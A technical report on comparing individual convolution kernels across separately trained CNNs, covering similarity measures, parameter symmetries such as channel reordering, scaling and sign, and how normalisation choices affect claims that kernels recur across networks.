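# Measuring similarity between individual convolution kernels across trained networks

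## Kernels, filters and the question of whether they recur

A convolutional neural network is a program, mostly for analysing images, whose main working parts are small grids of numbers called kernels. A typical kernel is a 3×3 grid. Its nine numbers, called weights, start at random values, and training gradually adjusts them until the network can do its task, such as naming the object in a photograph. These networks recognised handwritten characters in the 1990s. They spread through computer vision after one won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

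A large network holds thousands to millions of kernels. Researchers have claimed that roughly the same few shapes appear in networks trained separately, sometimes on quite different images. There is no obvious reason for this, since each network starts from different random numbers. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "the same" means for two grids of numbers.

### What a convolution computes

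The operation itself is simple arithmetic. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it, the kernel slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take a patch of four by four pixels, dark (value 2) except for a bright right-hand column (value 8), and a kernel with −1 down its left side and 1 down its right:

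```
patch             kernel            output
2  2  2  8        -1  0  1          0  18
2  2  2  8        -1  0  1          0  18
2  2  2  8        -1  0  1
2  2  2  8
```

In the top-left position, the kernel covers only 2s. Each row gives (−1×2) + (0×2) + (1×2) = 0, so the output is 0. One step to the right, each row is 2, 2, 8 and gives 6, so the output is 18. The output is two by two because a kernel of width *k* fits into an input of width *i* at *i* − *k* + 1 positions.

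The output maps where brightness rises from left to right. Flat regions give zero however bright they are, because the weights sum to zero. A mirrored patch, bright on the left, gives −18 at the edge.

The operation that neural networks call convolution is strictly cross-correlation, because convolution in signal processing rotates the kernel by 180 degrees before sliding it. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two are interchangeable when the kernel is learned, since training can arrive at the rotated version. Two kernels that look different can therefore perform the same operation under different conventions.

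### Kernels, filters and three kinds of convolution

Real inputs have several channels, each a separate grid. A colour photograph has three (red, green and blue), and deeper layers in a network often have hundreds. For each output channel, a regular convolution applies a separate kernel to each input channel and adds the results. The kernels for one output channel together form a filter, so a layer with two input channels and three output channels has three filters and six kernels. Many papers, however, use "filter" to mean a single two-dimensional kernel.

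For *N* input channels *X*<sub>j</sub> and *M* output channels *Y*<sub>i</sub>, the regular convolution is

$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} K_{i,j} * X_j, \qquad i = 1,\dots,M$$

where the star stands for the sliding operation. Every pair of input and output has its own kernel, so the layer holds *N*×*M* of them.

A depthwise convolution applies one kernel to each input channel and mixes nothing. To combine the channels, designers usually follow it with a pointwise convolution, whose 1×1 kernels are single numbers *W*<sub>i,j</sub> and therefore do no spatial work at all. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, write the pair of steps together as

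$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{i,j}\,(K_j * X_j)$$

The kernel has lost one of its indices, and the layer needs only *N* spatial kernels.

*MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), which made this design popular, gives the example of a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels. A regular convolution of this size has 262,144 kernels of size 3×3, or 2.36 million weights. The depthwise and pointwise pair has 512 spatial kernels and 0.27 million weights, nearly all of them in the pointwise step. The paper's network classified 71.7% of ImageNet test images correctly when built entirely from regular convolutions, and 70.6% when built with depthwise layers, which reduced its parameters to a seventh. A network can therefore use far fewer spatial kernels than regular layers provide while losing about one percentage point of accuracy.

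A regular layer adds each kernel's output to that of *N* − 1 others to form one output channel, whereas a depthwise kernel produces a channel on its own. This may explain why Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, saw clear repeating patterns in depthwise kernels but none in regular ones when they laid out random samples side by side.

### Why compare kernels

The oldest observation of recurring kernels comes from the first layer, which works directly on pixels. When drawn as pictures, its kernels tend to be either striped patches that detect edges at some angle or soft blobs of colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, a wave multiplied by a bell curve, which also describe the responses of cells in the visual cortex. By 2014, these shapes were so familiar that any other result on natural images made people suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug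 (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*). They appeared in both supervised classification and unsupervised training. However, this similarity was judged by eye and only in the first layer.

Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes. Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Performance dropped slightly with layer three and more with layers four to seven, partly because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and partly because the features had become specific to the original classes. This is evidence that early features are reusable, but it doesn't show that the two networks learned the same kernels,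 since a network can use copied features that it would never have learned on its own.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers at OpenAI, makes the stronger claim in the form that people now debate. It calls this claim universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the image that a neuron (or a combination of neurons) responds to, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In a convolutional layer, the weights connecting one channel to another form a small grid called a kernel, so the half of the claim about circuits is about kernels.

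Olah and colleagues labelled the claim that features recur across networks speculative, and noted that others had suggested it before under the name "convergent learning". They described their own evidence as anecdotal. They had found a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, in several architectures including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks. They also objected to earlier studies of correlated neurons because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond together on most photographs without being the same feature.

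Comparing activations means running the same images through two networks and checking whether their channels respond alike, so the result depends on the images and on every earlier layer. This dependence is one reason to compare weights directly, which requires no images. However, two kernels with the same weights may serve different functions if they receive different inputs.

Whether kernels recur also matters in practice, because engineers rarely train from scratch; they start from a network that someone has already trained and adjust it to their own images. If kernels come out much the same whatever the training images, the choice of starting network matters less. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) surveyed 1.4 billion kernels in *CNN Filter DB* and reached roughly that conclusion, provided that the original training data were plentiful and varied enough. Babaiee and colleagues (2025) went further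 and built networks with eight fixed kernels, which they called "master key filters", in place of thousands of learned ones.

Even if kernels recur across networks, that would not show that the networks need them. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained everything above it. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images, deep networks did about as well as usual, apparently because later layers compensated. The result may not hold everywhere, since Yosinski and colleagues had found that random lower layers did worse than learned ones on the much larger ImageNet.

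### Putting a number on similarity

The first step in comparing two kernels is to flatten each one by writing its rows one after another in a single list. The edge kernel from the example, called V because it detects vertical edges, becomes (−1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1). Any 3×3 kernel is then a point in nine-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two such points: subtract the lists entry by entry, square the differences, add them and take the root. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the arrows instead. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

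$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}, \qquad \cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. For V and five relatives the two measures give:

| Kernel compared with V | Rows | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V with the middle row doubled | (−1 0 1), (−2 0 2), (−1 0 1) | 1.41 | 0.94 |
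| V with every weight doubled | (−2 0 2), three times | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| V with 1 added to every weight | (0 1 2), three times | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| H, which is V after a quarter turn | (−1 −1 −1), (0 0 0), (1 1 1) | 3.46 | 0.00 |
| V with every sign reversed | (1 0 −1), three times | 4.90 | −1.00 |

Which kernel is closest to V depends on the measure. By Euclidean distance it is the one with the heavier middle row, and by cosine similarity it is the doubled copy, which has the same shape as V at twice the strength. Adding 1 to every weight lowers the cosine to 0.63, even though the differences between the weights stay the same. The kernel in the last row is V's mirror image, yet its cosine with V is −1, the lowest possible value.

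Principal components are the directions, at right angles to one another, along which a collection of kernels varies, ordered from most variance to least. Suppose a collection consists of 2V, −2V, H and −H. Each kernel is a list of nine numbers, but the collection varies only along V and H. The squared lengths are 24, 24, 6 and 6, which total 60, and 48 of that lies along V. So V's direction is the first principal component with 80% of the variance, H's is the second with 20%, and the other seven directions have none. Two coefficients now describe each kernel completely. For example, 2V has 4.90 on the first component and 0 on the second. Real collections rarely vary along only two directions, but Gavrikov and Keuper apply the same procedure to their 3×3 kernels, after subtracting the collection's average kernel.

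### Four choices behind every comparison

Any statement that two networks have similar kernels rests on four decisions, which papers do not always spell out.

One is the unit: a single kernel, a filter, or all the filters of a layer taken together. Chowers and Weiss chose the whole first layer. They measured how strongly its filters respond, on average, to each principal component *u*<sub>i</sub> of the image patches,

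$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2$$

where *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>K</sub> are the flattened filters, and then correlated these "energy profiles" between networks. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between networks with different random starts was 0.99, against about −0.13 between a trained network and its own starting point. That is striking consistency, but at the level of the layer. Imagine one network whose first layer contains V and H, and another whose first layer contains (V + H)/√2 and (V − H)/√2, which detect diagonal edges. Their energy profiles are identical, while no kernel in one has a cosine above 0.71 with any kernel in the other.

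Measured similarity also depends on normalisation, which is any change made to the weights before measuring. Gavrikov and Keuper divide each kernel by its largest absolute weight. Babaiee and colleagues (2024) subtract the kernel's mean and scale its length to 1. Both procedures make V and its doubled copy identical, but only subtracting the mean makes V and the version with 1 added identical.

Researchers must also decide which changes to ignore. A researcher who ignores quarter turns will count V, H and the mirrored V as one kernel found three times, while comparing the grids as they stand gives three kernels. Ignoring more changes makes it easier to find matches, including between unrelated kernels.

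The last decision is whether to compare pairs of kernels or distributions. Comparing pairs means searching network B for a partner to each kernel in network A, because the order of channels in a network is arbitrary. The alternative is to compare how the coefficients of all the kernels spread along each principal component, without matching individual kernels. Either method can find a match where the other finds a difference. Let A contain V + H and its negative, and B contain V − H and its negative. The two networks have the same coefficients along V and the same coefficients along H, yet every kernel in A is at right angles to every kernel in B. A network with ninety copies of V and ten of H, on the other hand, has the same shapes as one with ten of V and ninety of H, but a very different distribution.

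## Which changes to a kernel leave the network's output unchanged

A similarity measure can safely ignore a change to a kernel if the rest of the network can undo that change exactly. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has V, the vertical-edge kernel, while the other has 2V and halves the result in its next layer. They give the same output on every image, so the measure can ignore the difference in strength. A measure may also ignore a change that no other weights can undo, but then the researcher has decided to treat two different operations as one type.

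Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the exact case. Write *f*(θ, *x*) for the output of a network with weights θ on input *x*. A transformation *g* of the weights is a symmetry if

$$f(g\cdot\theta,\,x)=f(\theta,\,x)$$

for all weights and all inputs. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, set apart "accidental" equivalences, which hold only at particular weights. For instance, if a channel happens to output zero on every image, the weights that read it can take any value. A measure can't rely on such coincidences, because they vary from one trained network to the next.

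### Channel order

Take a greyscale image *X* and a first layer with two kernels, V for vertical edges and H for horizontal ones. After it comes a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The second layer applies kernel *A* to the first channel and *B* to the second:

$$Y = A*\mathrm{ReLU}(V*X) + B*\mathrm{ReLU}(H*X)$$

If H is stored first and V second, *Y* stays the same as long as *A* and *B* also change places, because the second layer then adds the same two terms in the other order. If *A* and *B* keep their places, *A* receives H's output and the network computes something else.

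Kozyra and Bronstein give the general rule. Let *W*<sub>t</sub> be the table of weights at one position *t* of the grid, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. Then reordering the channels means

$$W_t \mapsto P_{\text{out}}\,W_t\,P_{\text{in}}^{\top}\quad\text{for every position } t$$

where the two *P*s are the reorderings. They are the same at all nine positions of a 3×3 grid, so each kernel moves as a whole. Shuffling the weights inside a kernel gives a different convolution. A layer with 64 output channels has 64!, or about 10<sup>89</sup>, equivalent orderings, so comparing the fifth kernel of one network with the fifth of another means little until an assignment algorithm has paired the channels.

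Skip connections limit how channels can be reordered. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output channel by channel, so the channels of both must be in the same order. ResNet-18 has 20 convolutions, but Kozyra and Bronstein count only 12 sets of channels that can be reordered independently.

The restriction is tighter still in ConvNeXt, the architecture from which Babaiee and colleagues extracted their master key filters. Each block begins with a depthwise convolution, and skip connections run through all the blocks of a stage. Channel 5 therefore feeds the fifth depthwise kernel of every block in the stage, so any reordering must apply to all those blocks together (this is an original derivation). The third stage of the Tiny version has nine blocks, and pairing kernels separately in each one allows reorderings that would change the network's output.

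### Positive scaling

For any positive number α, ReLU(α*z*) = α ReLU(*z*), so doubling the kernel V doubles its channel's values after the ReLU, and halving the weights applied to that channel cancels the change. On the patch with a bright right-hand column, V gives 18 and 2V gives 36, and the ReLU leaves both values unchanged. Where V gives −18, both kernels give zero after the ReLU. If the layer adds a bias (a constant for each channel), the bias must be scaled by the same factor as the kernel.

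In a depthwise layer, each kernel has a channel to itself and can take its own factor. In a regular convolution the factor belongs to a channel, which restricts what can happen to a single kernel. If the input channels have been scaled by *e*<sub>j</sub> and the output channels are to be scaled by *d*<sub>i</sub>, the kernels must become

$$K_{i,j}\mapsto \frac{d_i}{e_j}\,K_{i,j}$$

This derivation is also original. The regular 512-channel layer from the MobileNets example has 262,144 kernels but at most 1,024 of these factors. Suppose one filter applies V to the first channel and 0.01H to the second. The network depends on this hundred-to-one ratio, but a measure that sets every kernel's length to 1 discards it. Normalising each kernel separately is therefore exact for depthwise layers with ReLU, but in regular layers it discards information that the network uses.

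Batch normalisation gives the same freedom for a different reason. It subtracts a channel's mean μ over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation *s*, then multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Doubling the filter doubles both μ and *s*, and in general

$$\frac{\alpha z-\alpha\mu}{\alpha s}=\frac{z-\mu}{s}$$

The factor cancels within the layer, so no later weight has to change and any activation function can follow. Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the cancellation slightly inexact. A trained network uses stored means and variances, which have to be rescaled along with the filter.

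### Sign

The activation function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). Flipping the sign of a filter and its bias therefore flips the sign of the channel they produce, and flipping the sign of the weights applied to that channel restores the network's output.

A depthwise kernel that feeds a pointwise layer directly has the same freedom, since there is no activation function in between and

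$$W_{i,j}\,(K_j*X_j)=(-W_{i,j})\,\big((-K_j)*X_j\big)$$

Any other nonzero factor would cancel in the same way.

With a ReLU in between, the kernel's sign matters. On the patch with the bright right-hand column, V gives 18 and −V gives −18, which the ReLU turns into 0. On the mirrored patch, V ends up at 0 instead. No later weight can turn 0 into 18, so V and −V are different detectors, V for dark-to-bright edges and −V for bright-to-dark ones.

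However, batch normalisation before the ReLU makes the sign reversible again. Flipping the filter's sign flips the sign of the normalised value (*z* − μ)/*s*, and flipping the gain's sign cancels this before the ReLU. This derivation is also original to this report. MobileNets uses this sequence after each depthwise layer. Gains usually start at 1, so training may seldom produce negative ones. If all the gains are positive, the kernel's sign determines which edges the channel detects. Multiplying each kernel by the sign of its gain before comparing would be safer than ignoring signs altogether.

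ConvNeXt is harder. As Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, describe it, the depthwise convolution passes its output to a layer normalisation and only then to a pointwise convolution. Layer normalisation works at each location in the image separately. It subtracts the mean of all the channels at that location and divides by their standard deviation, so a change to one channel affects the others. Here is what happens with four channels, before the learned gains and offsets:

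| | Channel values | Mean | Standard deviation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernels | 2, 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| First kernel reversed | −2, 0, −1, −1 | −1 | 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 |

Reversing the first output again gives 1.41 instead of 1.63, and the other three channels are wrong too, although their kernels never changed.

No adjustment of later weights can repair this for all inputs, as an original argument shows. Suppose the same number *t* is added to every channel. With the original kernels, the normalised output doesn't change, because subtracting the mean removes *t*. With one kernel reversed, *t* lowers that kernel's channel and raises all the others. As *t* grows, the normalised output approaches the same fixed pattern regardless of the channels' original values, but later layers would still have to produce many different outputs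 from it. Reversing the block's input channel instead doesn't help, because the skip connection carries that channel to every later block in the stage and then to another layer normalisation.

The error in a real ConvNeXt is probably much smaller than in the table. Reversing the sign of a channel of value *z* shifts the mean of *C* channels by 2*z*/*C*, and *C* runs from 96 to 768 in the Tiny version. If *z* equals one standard deviation, the other channels shift by about 0.02 standard deviations at 96 channels and 0.003 at 768. The reversed channel is off by roughly twice the mean across channels, which need not be small. Reversing all of a layer's kernels and biases together is exact, because every normalised value then changes sign and reversing the gains changes it back.

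The same argument applies to positive scaling. Lindeberg and colleagues treat the size of a ConvNeXt kernel as inessential, partly because the weights that combine the kernels' outputs can compensate for it. They say the same of a constant added to a kernel's weights, which centring removes. Because layer normalisation comes between the kernels and the combining weights, compensation for size is exact only if all the kernels in the layer scale by the same positive factor. Zhao and colleagues list layer normalisation among the layers that often have a scaling symmetry, and it does have one for such a common factor. Kozyra and Bronstein warn that the symmetry doesn't extend to scaling channels independently, so the relative sizes of kernels within a ConvNeXt layer affect its output.

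### What each activation function allows

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, bring reordering, scaling and sign under one definition. Let σ be an activation function that acts on each of *n* channels separately. They look for the invertible matrices *A* for which there is another invertible matrix *B* with

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for all } z$$

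*A* is a change made before the activation σ, and *B* is its effect afterwards. If *B* exists, the next layer can cancel it by multiplying its weights by the inverse of *B*. The matrices *A* for which such a *B* exists form what Godfrey and colleagues call the intertwiner group of σ.

The theorem covers any σ that is neither constant nor a straight line and is differentiable except at finitely many points. For such a function, *A* can only reorder channels and multiply each one by a number, and a multiplier is allowed only if it would be allowed for a single channel. The proof differentiates both sides of the equation with respect to one channel *z*<sub>j</sub>. The right-hand side then depends on *z*<sub>j</sub> alone. If a row of *A* mixed in a second channel, the left-hand side would also vary with that channel, contradicting this.

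In a ReLU network, no later layer can exactly undo a mixing of channels, such as replacing V and H with the diagonal detectors built from their sum and difference. Chowers and Weiss's energy profiles stay the same under that replacement, so they don't measure a difference that matters to the network's output.

What remains is to find the multipliers for each function:

- For ReLU, every positive number works and no negative number does. The group consists of reorderings combined with positive scalings.
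- For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that ConvNeXt uses, only 1 works, which leaves reorderings alone.
- For tanh, 1 and −1 work, so the group consists of reorderings combined with sign changes.

Godfrey and colleagues tabulate the multipliers for ReLU and GELU but not for tanh, so this report derives those from their theorem. Suppose tanh(λ*z*) = μ tanh(*z*) for all *z*. As *z* grows, the left side tends to 1 or −1, depending on the sign of λ, and the right side tends to μ, so μ is 1 or −1. The slopes at zero are λ and μ, so λ equals μ.

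Multiplying GELU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by roughly the same factor. GELU(1) is 0.84 and GELU(2) is 1.95, where exact scaling would give 1.68. For normally distributed inputs, Godfrey and colleagues estimated that the typical error approaches 0.127 times the factor when the factor is large, which is about 18% of the typical size of the output. In ConvNeXt, GELU follows the first pointwise convolution, so it limits which changes to the pointwise weights leave the output unchanged. For the depthwise kernels, this depends on the layer normalisation.

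Godfrey and colleagues tested the theory on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They changed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The network lost much less accuracy when the change randomly reordered and positively scaled the channels than when it was a random rotation that mixed them. They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained from a different random start, using a connecting layer that could only reorder and positively scale channels. At all but one of the layers they tried, the combined network came within ten percentage points of the originals' accuracy. With a connecting layer that could mix channels freely, it lost almost no accuracy. Exact symmetries therefore seem to explain a good part of the difference between separately trained networks, but not all.

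Layers joined by skip connections must all use the same *A*, so their channels must be rescaled, as well as reordered, in the same way. For networks whose activation is a power of the input, *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) shows that skip connections remove the continuous rescalings. Training can favour one version of a network over another with the same output. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, so the sizes of trained kernels aren't arbitrary even where the output doesn't depend on them.

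The classification may miss some symmetries, though essentially none for tanh. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) extends a theorem by Fefferman, which says that two feedforward tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to order and sign, given certain conditions on the weights. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and scaling. According to work by Grigsby and colleagues, reviewed by Zhao and colleagues, these are less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

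### Flips, rotations and shifts

The matrices in this classification act on channels and never move a weight within its grid, so flips, rotations and shifts need separate treatment. Write *F* for mirroring left to right. With stride 1 and no padding, sliding a mirrored kernel over a mirrored image gives the mirrored output:

$$F(K)*F(X)=F(K*X)$$

ReLU treats every position alike, so the relation carries through from layer to layer. Suppose the network ends by averaging each channel over all positions, which removes the last trace of the mirroring. If *F*θ stands for the network with all its kernels mirrored, then

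$$f(F\theta,\,Fx)=f(\theta,\,x),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad f(F\theta,\,x)=f(\theta,\,Fx)$$

The second form shows why this isn't a symmetry of the weights. On an ordinary photograph, the mirrored network gives the answer that the original network would give on the mirrored photograph. The same derivation, which is new in this form, works for quarter turns. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) covers the special case in which every kernel is its own mirror image. Mirroring the input of such a layer mirrors its output, which isn't generally true for arbitrary kernels.

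Mirroring all the kernels leaves the output roughly unchanged if the network has learned to treat a picture and its mirror image alike. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) examines the 64 first-layer filters of two such networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, each filter is either close to symmetric or has a mirrored twin in the same layer, so mirroring the whole layer is nearly the same as reordering its channels. The twins are less alike in the other network, whose training images included mirrored copies. Even where the match is good, the symmetry is approximate and applies to the complete set of filters, so it does not imply that flipping a single filter would leave the output unchanged.

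Mirroring V left to right reverses its sign. Rotating V by a quarter turn produces H, which outputs 0 everywhere on an image that varies only from left to right, so later layers cannot recover the edge from that channel.

Ignoring orientation is therefore a decision about what counts as a type of feature. It suits a researcher asking whether all networks learn edge detectors, but not one asking whether one kernel could replace another. Lindeberg and colleagues describe four of the eight master key filters as off-centre edge detectors at a very fine scale, two as centred edge detectors, one as a sharpening kernel and one as a blob. A measure that ignored sign, flips and quarter turns could reduce these eight to about four.

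Shifts are a partial exception, because the next layer can sometimes undo them. A 3×3 kernel whose rows are all (−1 1 0) and one whose rows are all (0 −1 1) detect the same edge one pixel apart, yet their cosine similarity is −0.5. If a filter shifts one pixel to the right, its output map moves one pixel to the left, and the next layer can compensate by shifting the kernels applied to this channel one pixel to the left. *The Geometry of Polynomial Group Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) proves, for an idealised kind of network, that typical filters give the same function only if they differ by such compensating shifts and by rescaling. In an ordinary network, the left column of the next layer's kernels must also be all zeros, because the shift pushes it off the grid, and the compensation can still fail at the borders of the image.

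A pointwise layer cannot undo a shift in one of its input channels, because it combines the channels separately at each position. A channel that has moved by one pixel no longer lines up with the others. Shifting a single depthwise kernel that feeds a pointwise layer, as in MobileNets and ConvNeXt, therefore generally changes the network's output, so ignoring shifts when comparing such kernels is a choice, as ignoring rotations is.

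The table lists the cases. Biases and stored statistics change along with the kernels where necessary.

| Change | Architecture | Exact? | What undoes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder channels | Same activation function on every channel | Yes, if layers joined by skip connections share the order | Same reordering of the next layer's inputs | Kozyra and Bronstein |
| Scale a filter by a positive factor | ReLU next | Yes | Inverse factor in the next layer | Godfrey and colleagues |
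| Scale a filter by a positive factor | Batch normalisation next | Yes, apart from a tiny constant | Cancels by itself | Zhao and colleagues |
| Scale a filter by a positive factor | GELU next, no normalisation | No | – | Godfrey and colleagues |
| Reverse a filter's sign | tanh next | Yes | Sign change in the next layer | Zhao and colleagues |
| Reverse a filter's sign | ReLU next, no normalisation | No | – | Godfrey and colleagues |
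| Reverse a filter's sign | Batch normalisation, then ReLU | Yes | Sign change of the gain | Original derivation |
| Reverse one depthwise kernel's sign | Pointwise layer directly next | Yes | Sign change in the pointwise weights | Original derivation |
| Scale or reverse one depthwise kernel | ConvNeXt | No, though the error may be small | – | Original derivation |
| Scale or reverse all depthwise kernels of a layer alike | ConvNeXt | Yes, apart from a tiny constant when scaling | Scaling cancels by itself; gains reverse the sign | Original derivation |
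| Flip or rotate one kernel | Any | No, unless the kernel is symmetric | – | Original derivation |
| Flip or rotate all kernels | Stride 1, no padding, average over positions at the end | Only if the input changes too | Same flip or rotation of the input | Original derivation |
| Shift a filter | Spatial convolution next, with room in its grid | Yes, away from the borders | Opposite shift in the next layer | Original derivation |
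| Shift one depthwise kernel | Pointwise layer next | No | – | Original derivation |

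## Scaling and centring a kernel before measuring distance

Researchers rarely compare kernels exactly as they come out of a trained network. They first rescale the weights, and sometimes subtract a constant from them, so that kernels of the same shape end up close together. Two 3×3 kernels show how much depends on this step:

```
blur            spot
1  2  1         -1 -1 -1
2  4  2         -1  8 -1
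1  2  1         -1 -1 -1
```

On an area where every pixel has the value 10, the blur kernel gives 160 and the spot kernel gives 0. On a chequerboard of 0s and 10s, the blur kernel gives 80 everywhere, while the spot kernel alternates between 40 and −40. The blur kernel keeps brightness and erases the finest detail, and the spot kernel does the reverse. Yet centring the kernels, which means subtracting each kernel's mean weight, raises their cosine similarity from 0.39 to 0.86.

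### Four ways to prepare a kernel

Write *x* and *y* for two flattened kernels, *m*<sub>x</sub> for the mean weight of *x*, and ‖*x*‖ for its length. The simplest option is to measure the Euclidean distance ‖*x* − *y*‖ between the raw weights. The other three replace each kernel, before measuring, by one of

$$\frac{x}{\max_i |x_i|},\qquad \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},\qquad \frac{x-m_x}{\lVert x-m_x\rVert}$$

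Gavrikov and Keuper use the first formula to study the structure of their kernels separately from the size of the weights. Cosine similarity already includes the second, division by length. Babaiee and colleagues use the third for their 5×5 and 7×7 kernels, but for 3×3 kernels they use min–max scaling, which subtracts the smallest weight and divides by the range, so that the weights run from 0 to 1.

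The table gives the resulting distances for three pairs. V is the vertical-edge kernel from earlier, and V + 1 is V with 1 added to every weight.

| Preparation | What it discards | V and 2V | V and V + 1 | Blur and spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.45 | 3.00 | 8.25 |
| Divide by largest absolute weight | Strength | 0 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Divide by length | Strength | 0 | 0.86 | 1.10 |
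| Centre, then divide by length | Strength and offset | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Min–max scaling | Strength and offset | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Distances in different rows have different units, but the order within a row is meaningful. The two methods that discard only strength order the pairs differently. Dividing by the largest weight leaves V further from V + 1 than blur is from spot, while dividing by length leaves it closer.

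Part of the reason is that a single weight sets the scale in the first method. If one of V's weights changes from 1 to 2, dividing by the largest weight halves the other five nonzero weights. The altered kernel then lies 46% of V's length away from V, compared with 31% after division by length. Dividing by length also means that distance and cosine similarity always rank pairs in the same order, because the squared distance between two kernels of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(*x*, *y*).

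Gavrikov and Keuper subtract the collection's average kernel from every kernel before computing principal components. This is different from centring, which subtracts each kernel's own mean. They subtract the same nine numbers from V and V + 1, so the difference between the two does not change. Their survey therefore keeps each kernel's offset, which Babaiee and colleagues' surveys discard.

A raw 3×3 kernel has nine free numbers. Scaling it leaves eight, and centring it as well leaves seven. For a 7×7 kernel, the count drops only from 49 to 47, but the offset that centring removes can still greatly affect what the kernel computes.

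### What scaling does to near-zero kernels

Many trained kernels are close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper call a kernel sparse if every weight lies within a small threshold of zero. In their collection of regular 3×3 layers, an average of 12% of a layer's kernels are sparse, but the share varies widely. More than half of the layers have under 1% sparse kernels, while in about a tenth, most kernels are sparse.

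Their scaling leaves a kernel alone only if all its weights are exactly zero. Any other kernel comes out with a largest absolute weight of 1, as in this invented example:

```
before                       after
 0.001  -0.002   0.001        0.5  -1.0   0.5
 0.000   0.002  -0.001        0.0   1.0  -0.5
-0.002   0.001   0.000       -1.0   0.5   0.0
```

For pixel values between 0 and 10, the original's output stays between −0.05 and 0.05, while V's can reach 30. After scaling, the original has length 2.00 and V has length 2.45.

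Suppose half of a layer's kernels are copies of V and the other half are weak ones like this. Before scaling, the weak half holds less than 0.001% of the total squared length, which is roughly what principal components divide up. Dividing each kernel by its largest weight raises that share to 40%, and dividing by its length raises it to 50%. If the weak weights are noise, these kernels all point in different directions, so scaling them up makes the layer look more varied than it is.

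Because of the scaling symmetries described earlier, however, a depthwise kernel with tiny weights can have as much influence as a large one. The inflation is therefore mainly a concern for surveys of regular layers, such as Gavrikov and Keuper's. A researcher could check whether it changes the result of such a survey by repeating the analysis without the shortest kernels, or by weighting each kernel by its squared length.

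Centring and then scaling can inflate noise even in a strong kernel. Adding 1 to every weight of the weak kernel above gives a kernel that sums nine pixels with almost equal weights, and removing it would seriously harm the network. Centring removes the 1s and leaves the noise, which scaling then brings up to full size. The centred cosine between this strong kernel and the useless weak one is therefore exactly 1. A perfectly uniform kernel has no centred cosine, because its length after centring is zero.

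### Fitting one kernel by another

Babaiee and colleagues use a looser definition of similarity in their work on master key filters. They count a trained kernel *y* as a version of a candidate *x* if *ax* + *b* is close to *y* for some numbers *a* and *b*. They call this a linear shift, although it does not move the kernel spatially. Multiplying by *a* scales every weight, and adding *b* offsets every weight by the same amount.

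To find the best *a* and *b*, they minimise the squared error over all *n* weights:

$$E(a,b)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-ax_i-b)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives *b* = *m*<sub>y</sub> − *a m*<sub>x</sub>. Put this back into *E*, and only the centred kernels remain. With *p* = *x* − *m*<sub>x</sub> and *q* = *y* − *m*<sub>y</sub>,

$$E(a)=\lVert q-ap\rVert^2=\lVert q\rVert^2-2a\,(p\cdot q)+a^2\lVert p\rVert^2$$

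This is a parabola in *a*, with its lowest point at *a* = (*p*·*q*)/‖*p*‖². The error there is

$$E_{\min}=\lVert q\rVert^2-\frac{(p\cdot q)^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2}=\lVert q\rVert^2\,(1-\rho^2),\qquad \rho=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$$

Here ρ is the centred cosine, which statisticians know as the Pearson correlation. Dividing by ‖*q*‖², the variation of *y* around its own mean, gives the relative error:

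$$\frac{E_{\min}}{\lVert q\rVert^2}=1-\rho^2$$

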